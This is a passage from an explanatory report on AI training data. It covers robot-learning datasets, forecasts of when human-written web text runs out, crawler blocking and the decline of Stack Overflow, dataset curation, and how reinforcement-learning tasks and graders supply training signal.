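where D is the number of recorded action sequences and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Unlike the formula for language models, this one has no floor, so it can't be right for indefinitely large datasets.

Model size also mattered. Generalist AI's models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This contrasts with Waymo's small models, perhaps because they received a tidy description of the scene, while Generalist AI's worked from raw sensor data.

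The company also tested GEN-0 on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which version they were judging. More pretraining raised the success rate even when the robot had only 5.6 hours of data for the task. The best results, with success rates of up to 99%, also required more than 550 hours of task data. General data therefore replaced only some of the specialised data at that stage.

Generalist AI says that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume. Its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets only weakly supports this, because errors on dexterous tasks differ by less than 5% across the datasets and the company doesn't give their sizes. Surprisingly, combining two types of data from the same supplier led to a prediction error about 3% higher than using either type alone, although the mixture did better on another measure.

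GEN-1, which followed in April 2026, needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Its pretraining used no robot data at all, only recordings from devices worn by people. Generalist AI reports these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

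The step from no pretraining to GEN-0 is good evidence that recordings of people can help robots. The step to GEN-1 is weaker evidence about the effect of data. The company roughly doubled the dataset, but it also used more computation, improved the training method, let the robot learn from its own attempts and changed how the model runs. Doubling the data would not normally raise a success rate from 50% to 99%.

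All of these figures come from a company that sells the models, and they cover simple tasks. Generalist AI acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Its longest demonstrations included 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts in a row. By the same reasoning as for road deaths, 200 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and 86 with up to 3.4%. A factory that packs thousands of boxes a day would need longer tests.

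Humanoid Guide, a product catalogue, lists another model, GEN-1.5, released in August 2026. The catalogue repeats the claim that the model can copy a task from a video of three to twelve seconds without changing its weights. If independent tests confirmed this, robots would have an equivalent of in-context learning, and each new task would need almost no task-specific data.

### Levine's case against substitutes

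Sergey Levine, a Berkeley researcher and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, doubts that developers can avoid collecting large amounts of data from real robots. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he calls simulations, human videos and hand-held grippers surrogate data and compares them to a spork, which can serve as a fork or a spoon but isn't very good as either.

Levine argues that surrogate data may become less useful as models improve. Such data help only when the behaviour works on the real robot, the surrogate method can record it, and the model treats the surrogate and real settings as similar enough to apply what it learned in one to the other. A more capable model can better distinguish a simulated kitchen from a real one, or a human hand from a metal gripper. It may then learn separate behaviour for each, so less carries over. The developer can hide the differences,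 for example by removing the human arm from the picture, but the model then loses information it could have used. Levine accepts surrogate data as a supplement to real experience, but not as a replacement.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One compared robot learning to tennis, where players build most of their skill through drills and then adapt to real opponents. Another suggested that if developers vary a simulation enough, the real world will be just one more variation for the model. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute's project, holds a similar view. His group generated 94,200 simulated environments, and the resulting model could do several tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers attempted only tasks with rigid or hinged objects. They left cloth, food, liquids and tight-fitting parts as an open problem, and those make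 up much of the work in a home.

Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics start-up Skild, also expects that enough variety in simulation will prepare robots for the real world. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated training, one of Skild's models could still control a four-legged robot when engineers sawed its legs in half. That is impressive evidence for walking, but most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI did not share his optimism about manipulation.

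If it holds up, GEN-1 is the hardest result to reconcile with Levine's position. Nearly all of its data came from people, with real robot data as a supplement. But wearable devices avoid some of the problems he describes because they record real objects with real friction. The tasks were also simple. Levine's argument implies that the mismatch will matter more as models become more capable, and a test on folding boxes can't rule that out. All three sides also have a commercial interest. Levine's company collects robot data, Generalist AI relies on wearables, and Skild relies on simulation.

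### Learning from robots at work

Goldberg and Levine agree that robots doing useful work will eventually be the best source of data. Goldberg's example is Ambi, whose machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years. They recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Ambi later used what it had learned from sorting packages to build machines that stack them.

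Goldberg thinks companies should get such robots working by combining learned models with conventional engineering, in which separate modules use geometry and physics to plan each movement. He expects learned models to overtake this approach eventually. For now, he argues, the conventional parts make the robot reliable enough for a customer to buy, and it starts collecting data only after that.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robot model π*0.6 had improved through practice on real tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes. The model trained on its own attempts and on corrections from human operators. A second network estimated how close the robot was to finishing, so that the developers could tell which actions had helped. The company said this training more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. Those are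 large gains from a modest amount of experience, though the company tested its own system.

How much a robot learns on the job depends on the task. In an interview for the podcast Automated, Levine borrowed from child psychology the idea that learning is fastest on tasks slightly beyond what the learner can already do. A robot that folds the same box perfectly all day learns almost nothing. Most industrial robots do repetitive work of this kind, and Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data they produce.

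Pathak calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because a robot has to be useful before a customer will let it work, and it needs data to become useful. Levine told Patel in 2025 that he therefore thinks less about when general-purpose robots will be finished than about when robots will start improving through their own work. He thought they could start very soon. A company can start earlier by choosing a narrower job, but the data will then be less varied, as with Ambi's sorting machines.

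## How much human-made text there is and what curation adds

Language-model developers started with a huge record of human work already on the web, which roboticists lacked. But according to Semafor, Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch, said in 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the data used to train AI was growing by 200%. At those rates the supply will eventually run short, although developers can get more out of the same amount of text by selecting it well.

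### A forecast that came too early

Epoch made the best-known forecast of when developers would run out of text. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text in about 2024, with a 90% range that ended in 2025, and low-quality text some time between 2030 and 2050. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the forecast allowed for no major gains in data efficiency. When polled, the team put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040 at only about 20%.

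The 2022 forecast of when developers would run out of high-quality text proved wrong, largely because better filtering made much more of the web usable. In 2024, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of about 10 trillion for the whole stock of high-quality text. Epoch AI later explained that it had assumed high-quality text was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections, such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five.

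### How the estimate is built

The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of useful tokens from the number of web pages in Google's index.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens |
| Share worth keeping after filtering | 10–40% |
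| Gain from making several passes | 3–5 times |
| Effective stock | 300–400 trillion tokens |

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives about 440 trillion tokens. The raw stock in the table is higher because it comes from a simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each figure. Its 95% range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how many pages the index holds.

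If developers keep a fifth of the raw stock, they have about 100 trillion unique tokens, so most of the effective stock consists of repeats.

Villalobos and colleagues checked the estimate by counting what people write instead of what Google indexes. They estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total over the years. The total is an upper bound because it includes text on closed platforms that search engines can't read.

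For demand, they began with the largest datasets of 2024, which held about 10 trillion tokens, and a historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. Four years of growth at that rate gives about 330 trillion tokens in 2028. They also projected demand from the growth of computing power. Training takes 6ND operations, and the best split uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and

D = √(20C/6)

where C is the training computation. A run of 5×10^28 operations, which they expected in 2028, would use about 410 trillion tokens. Combining the two projections gave a median date of 2028 and an 80% range from 2026 to 2032.

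The date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock because demand grows so quickly. If the true stock is *x* times the estimate, the date moves by ln *x*/ln 2.4 years, so a stock ten times larger would last only another 2.6 years. This is why raising the estimate from about 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens moved the forecast date only four years later.

Training small models on extra text matters about as much. At five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the same computation uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which moves the projected date to 2027. At a hundred times the usual number, it uses ten times as much text, which moves the date to 2025.

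### Where developers stand in 2026

The forecast period has begun, but developers do not publish enough about their datasets for outsiders to check the forecast. If dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would reach about 86 trillion in 2026, close to the number of unique tokens left after filtering. If the largest training runs use hundreds of trillions of tokens, the top of Patel's range, they must either repeat most of the usable public text or draw on other sources.

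Other sources of human data are less helpful than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would seriously violate privacy. They estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they thought too little to prevent a shortage. Paying people to write general text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

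Models could keep improving for a while after developers had used up the text. Epoch AI calculated that a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could still make gains by building larger models, with a benefit equivalent to growing the usual training run up to a hundredfold. After that, improvement would level off. Nicolas Papernot, a machine-learning researcher outside Epoch, questioned in Fortune (2024) whether developers need ever-larger models. His point is strongest for narrow systems, because their data only have to cover one task.

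### Websites that turn crawlers away

These estimates include text that its owners don't want AI companies to use. A website can ask automated visitors, called crawlers, to stay away by listing them in a file named robots.txt. The file has no legal force, but major search engines respect it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three widely used training collections, using monthly archived copies to track how each site's rules had changed since 2016. The share of tokens in these collections that came from sites completely barring at least one major AI developer or web archive rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that sites could use to block them.

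These shares overstate the loss for most companies, because a site counts as restricted if it bars any one of them. Among the largest sources in one collection, sites holding 26% of the tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13% for Anthropic, 10% for Google's AI crawler and 4% for Meta. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt. Sites whose terms restricted crawling held 45% of that collection's tokens. Most crawlers ignore such terms, though a site may be able to enforce them in court.

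Losing this much text hardly changes when the supply runs out. By the formula above, losing 7% of the stock brings the date forward by about a month, and losing a third by less than six months. The effect on coverage is more serious. Sites that barred at least one crawler held nearly 45% of the news text among the largest sources, up from 3% a year earlier. Developers keep the copies they already hold, so blocks mainly reduce the supply of recent text. A developer who respected every block might have little news from 2026, despite having plenty from 2022.

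Longpre and colleagues expected restrictions to keep spreading, and blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

Some owners sell access instead, and others have sued. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books. If an average book has 100,000 words, those books contain about 60 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the web. At the same price per token, the usable web would cost about $2.4 trillion. Although a piracy settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, the comparison suggests that developers can afford to pay for small, valuable collections but need most of their text to be nearly free.

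### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Early language models learned to program partly from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could ask a model instead, and many stopped posting.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared posting on Stack Overflow with posting on four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which the free version did badly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The true effect was probably larger, because some users of the other sites also had access to ChatGPT.

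The site has since lost nearly all of its new questions. These monthly counts come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026):

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real decline may be steeper.

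The comparison with other sites makes ChatGPT a convincing cause of the sudden drop after its release, and later models could answer many more of the questions people used to post. But ChatGPT can't explain all of the decline, because the monthly total had already halved by the time it appeared. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderation.

The loss matters less for training if models can already answer the missing questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that easy questions about the programming language Python disappeared fastest. Over three years, the share of basic questions fell from 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Topics with few earlier questions also gained share. Many of the lost questions probably repeated older ones, so the share of new posts that are informative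 may have risen.

If the Python percentages apply to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%, even though their share of all questions rose. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts in the first six months, and no significant change in how readers rated the posts.

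Models can still train on old answers, but there will be far fewer public records of what goes wrong with new software and how somebody fixed it. A Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself. That fairly describes the archive, but not the questions that nobody posts. Stack Overflow has still found buyers for its content. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI made an agreement with the company in 2024 to use it, and according to Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?*, Stack Overflow's owner reported growing revenue from the business.

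Programmers may be withdrawing from other public forums too. *Coding Alone?* reports that on GitHub, where developers share and discuss code, their output became less closely linked to how much they took part in public reviews and discussions. Their conversations with AI systems may contain the same kind of knowledge, but those records belong to the companies that run the systems.

### From a web crawl to a training set

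If new public text is harder to get, developers have more reason to make good use of old text. They start from a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. Most open datasets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of over 250 billion pages.

A downloaded web page is typically 10 to 20 times larger than its text, because most of the file is code for layout, menus and advertisements. If the page explains how to mend a bicycle tyre, an extraction program has to keep the instructions and discard the rest. A poor program leaves scraps of menu in every document or drops the tables and formulas that a model could have learned from.

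A hundred other sites may have copied the same instructions. To remove the copies, a program breaks each page into short, overlapping runs of words and computes a compact fingerprint from them. Pages with nearly identical fingerprints are probably copies, so the program keeps only one. Without this step, the developer would train the model on some pages hundreds of times and use computation to memorise them.

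Simple rules then discard pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain mostly symbols. A quality classifier, usually a small model that needs little compute, scores the rest. In one common method, the developer collects examples of desirable text, such as clear explanations, and trains the classifier to distinguish them from random pages. A more direct method is to train small models on different samples, see which samples raise their test scores, and train the classifier to recognise similar text. Either way, the classifier reflects the developer's idea of what is useful, so one that favours textbook prose may discard a forum post explaining how to free a rusted wheel nut.

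Finally, the developer mixes the filtered pages with other sources, such as code, books and scientific papers, and decides how often to draw from each. A study that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that models performed much better when web pages made up 40–70% of a collection that also included curated sources.

How strictly to filter data depends on the size of the training run. In one study, ordinary filtering reduced part of Common Crawl to 20% of its original size, and a model did best when trained on the better half of what remained, or 10% of the original. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, so keeping 10% leaves 13 trillion, and a run of 100 trillion tokens would need almost eight passes over them. Keeping 40% instead would reduce that to about two passes, but the average page would be worse.

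Villalobos and colleagues doubted that better selection would help much with a data shortage. One study they cite found that pruning helped less than tripling the dataset, and another found that selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. More recent evidence suggests that the gains from curation as a whole can be much larger.

### Old recipes on new data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that compared improvements in data with improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented model recipe and a public text collection. A recipe includes the network's design, its starting weights and the procedure that updates them. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web crawl.

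They trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and collection, using about 3×10^18 operations for each. To see how performance changed with computation, they also trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, with at least three runs for each point. At each budget, they searched for the best split between model size and amount of text. Every run used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

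Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests of mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing the models' losses would have been misleading, because some collections are easier to predict than others. They then calculated a compute multiplier for each improvement. If a newer collection lets a model reach the old score with a tenth of the computation, its multiplier is 10.

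| | Newer data | Newer recipes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier per year | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Multiplier from 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 | 3.7 | About 15 |

By this measure, data improved training efficiency 3.2 times as much as recipes did. Because multipliers compound, counting doublings is a fairer comparison. Newer data contributed about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and newer recipes 1.9, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

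The newer collections seem to have won mainly because their text was more useful for the tests, since even the oldest collection, OpenWebText, had enough text for every run. It contains 9 billion tokens, and the largest runs would have used about 6 billion at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the two gains don't multiply to 44

Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives about 44, but the combined gain of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. Varying the yearly figure by one standard deviation either way gives a range of 11 to 20. This shortfall seems to contradict another of Patel and Han's results. When they predicted each combination's score by adding one effect for its recipe and another for its data, the sum explained 88% of the variation. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

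The figures are consistent because the sum is in test-score points and the multipliers are in computation. Converting points to computation depends on how quickly scores rise with computation. If tenfold more computation normally adds 5 points, newer data that add 5.4 points are equivalent to 10^(5.4/5), or 12 times the computation. A newer recipe that adds 2.8 points is equivalent to 3.6 times. Together they add 8.2 points, which at the same rate would be equivalent to 44 times.

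But suppose the new recipe and new data together make scores rise faster, by 7 points for each tenfold increase in computation. A smaller cut in computation then brings the combined system's score back down to the old level, so the 8.2-point gain is equivalent to only 10^(8.2/7), or about 15, times as much computation. In this example, the multipliers do not multiply even though the score gains add exactly. The numbers are invented to show how this can happen.

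Combining the newest recipe and data may also yield somewhat less than the sum of their separate gains. The additive formula explains 88% of the variation, which leaves room for such a shortfall, and each of the 49 combinations was run only once. Whatever the cause, a forecaster should use the combined figure rather than multiply the separate ones.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Patel and Han stress how small their models were. Their largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, is about five million times smaller than the 5×10^25 that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for models such as Gemini Ultra. Small models have little room for useless information, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Frontier developers also train on so much text that a strict filter would force them to repeat the text that remained many times.

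The experiment may undervalue recipes for a similar reason. Patel and Han argue that much research on models has made larger runs possible, for example by preventing training from breaking down as networks and computer clusters grow. Such improvements save little computation in a small run that would have worked anyway. Patel and Han also had limited resources to tune each recipe's settings, so they consider the recipe multipliers less certain than the error bars indicate.

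The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES tests ordinary English prose, and training on patents helps little with that. A test of programming or law might have reversed the order. "Better data" here means data better suited to these ten tests, so some of the apparent progress could come from a closer match between the text and the questions.

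### Data or algorithms

The experiment followed a proposal that Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made in 2025. Forecasters often divide progress into growth in computation and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge argued that much of this algorithmic progress is better data. He pointed out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 although their designs are almost identical, and attributed the difference to larger datasets aimed at the skills that developers test. He admitted that his case rested mostly on experience, and suggested checking it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han's results support his argument, at least for small models.

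In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found Millidge's case plausible but incomplete. Ho's best guess is that better software, including data, cuts the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that implies a gain of about a millionfold. He doubts that design changes alone could produce a gain that large, since the two models look fairly similar. Better data would help explain it, but some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

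His other explanation is that some algorithms save more computation in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that transformers replaced from 2017. Suppose the avoidable loss falls with computation C as C^(−b) for LSTMs and as C^(−a) for transformers, where *a* is larger. The compute multiplier then grows in proportion to C^(1−b/a). If *b* is 20% smaller than *a*, every thousandfold increase in computation quadruples the multiplier.

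They estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold in very small runs and 77-fold at the scale of 2017. Extending the trend to 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage, assuming developers still divided their budgets between model size and text in the old way. Switching to the split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplied this by 3.7, and smaller changes multiplied it by about 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, while an earlier estimate that Ho helped produce put all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

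A co-author of the paper has warned readers against crediting the remaining factor of 6.5 to data. It also includes better tokenizers, many small innovations and any error in the estimates, and the authors ran no experiments that compared datasets. Revised calculations roughly doubled the remainder from 3.2 in an earlier version of the paper. The co-author added that the method measures loss, which may not reflect how better data affect performance on actual tasks.

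The main estimate is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the conclusion depends on extrapolating the trend over about five orders of magnitude of computation. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the result.

The two experiments' findings are more compatible than their headline numbers make them seem. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Both teams found only modest savings from later improvements to the recipe. Algorithms could therefore account for most of the progress since 2012, and data for most of it since 2019.

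It is rarely possible to tell from published models whether data or methods caused an improvement, because companies change both together. One participant in an online debate noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the computation, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. But Gopher's dataset also contained about 20 times as much text from books, and DeepMind may have tuned its training better.

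Estimates of how much datasets differ also vary somewhat. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the newest collection, DCLM, reportedly cut computation by a factor of ten, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other. This pattern fits a sudden improvement in filtering better than steady progress, so it is a weak basis for projecting a yearly rate.

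Selecting pages from the same crawl can't produce such gains indefinitely. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are subsets of Common Crawl, and a filter can only keep what somebody has already written. Developers now pay for much of what the web lacks. Scale AI and Surge AI supply training examples written and checked by people, and Millidge put their revenue at around $1 billion each. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Developers had to do little more than download and sort web text, but they have to pay for each of these new examples.

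## Making data to order

A developer can use computation to make new examples, without paying a person for each one, if one program can attempt a task and another can score the attempt. Board games are the easiest case, because a program can score a game by applying the rules.

### Self-play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any human games. The program began with random moves and played both sides of every game. Before each move it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. The search looked further ahead than the network, so its choice of move was usually better than the network's first guess. At the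 end of each game, the rules determined the result. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had favored and to predict results more accurately. The improved network guided the search in later games.

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, or about 1,400 games a second. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need 5,000 years. Most of the hardware made data, with 5,000 chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and lost none.

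Games have advantages that most tasks lack. A simulated chess game is identical to a real one, whereas a simulated robot hand only approximates a real hand. The rules also make the result of each game clear. When a program learns by playing itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so the games stay challenging but winnable.

### From rules to graders

Unlike games, office work and programming have no fixed rules for determining success, so developers have to create them. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published a study with Epoch AI of the industry that does this, based on calls and messages with 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. They describe an RL environment as the software in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In a typical coding task, the model gets a software project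 as it was before someone fixed a bug. It can read and change files and run the program, and the grader then runs tests to check whether the bug is gone.

Coding tasks are comparatively easy to produce because programmers have left so many records of their work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated method that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept the accepted changes that came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the human fix. The method kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original collection. Developers can make more by having a model insert bugs into working code and keeping the bugs that make a test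 fail.

In practice, a model learns from a task only while it passes some attempts and fails others. A few thousand tasks therefore can't supply unlimited useful data, even though each can produce any number of rollouts.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A widely used training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, shows why. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, perhaps 64, and each attempt gets a weight equal to

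(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one attempt in 64 passes, it gets a weight of about +7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13. If half pass, each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

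Suppose the model passes a task with probability *p* and makes G independent attempts. They all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so the chance that the group teaches anything is

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
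| 99% | 15% | 47% | 72% |

Larger groups of attempts don't save much compute on very hard tasks. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts to see one success, however the attempts are grouped.

The table also slightly overstates the value of hard tasks. When only one or two attempts in a group succeed, the update depends almost entirely on them, and they may have succeeded by luck. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) cites work showing that the signal is noisiest, relative to its strength, at pass rates near zero.

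*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested a simple remedy. It discarded every group in which all attempts passed or all failed, and kept sampling until it had a full batch of mixed groups. Adding this step after several other changes to the method raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 42% to 50%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that test performance was worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86). This is weaker evidence, because a less capable model will fail more problems whatever the training method.

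The formula assumes that a score is either pass or fail and that the method compares attempts only within a group. Partial credit can reveal differences between failed attempts. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. But learning only what didn't work is of limited use when there are thousands of other things to try.

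Developers therefore want tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model cannot yet do, since it may become able to do them as it improves. The same interviewee suggested replacing a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An environment may last for years, but many of its tasks will become too easy.

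Human demonstrations can make a hard task easier for a model to learn from its own attempts. If training on a few worked examples raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 2%, the share of 64-attempt groups with at least one success to learn from rises from 6% to 73%. Getting each useful group then takes about a twelfth as many attempts.

### How little a long attempt reveals

Reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the computation it takes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets one pass-or-fail score, which is worth at most 1 bit. That is 30,000 times less information per token. For tasks that take a million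 tokens, the factor is 3 million.

A score provides a full bit only when the model passes half the time. For a pass rate *p*, the average information in a score is

−p·log₂ p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 0.14 bits of information when the pass rate is 2%, and 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its search supplied a training target for every move, so each game gave the network far more to learn from than the final result alone.

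Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may fall further short of the limit in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than 1 bit. The bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment is hardly worth learning.

Beren Millidge builds on that last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He says that reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, which is hard to explain if information per token is what matters. His theory, which he calls speculative, is that nearly all the information in pretraining concerns things other than the task, while the few bits from a grader all concern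 success. As evidence, he notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal on every token but works less well than reinforcement learning. The theory also implies that reinforcement learning can only make small changes to an already strong model, since a few bits could never teach a model a language from scratch.

A small experiment supports both sides. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a model with 500 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, once on correct answers and once with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Both methods raised its accuracy on new sums from 77% to about 94%. The model trained on answers stored about 193 bits of information specific to its 2,000 training examples, while the one trained with GRPO stored about 57.

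They then planted secret codes in the training data for another task, so that the model could answer some questions only by remembering the codes. Training on answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed 1,536 times during training and was right at most 10 times. A grader can reward only answers that a model already produces, so reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts that the model cannot work out.

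### Whether more reinforcement learning becomes too expensive

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a second paper by Ord, uses charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models to estimate the returns on computation. Letting a model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much computation.

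Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their budgets. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by less than 10%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning ability. He expected later gains to come mainly from letting models think for longer, which users pay for each time they use a model.

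Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this cost falls quickly. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in a difficult mathematics test. By December, a newer model needed 5 million, and the cost had fallen about threefold even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because he had few data points and because better training methods and tasks can change the slope.

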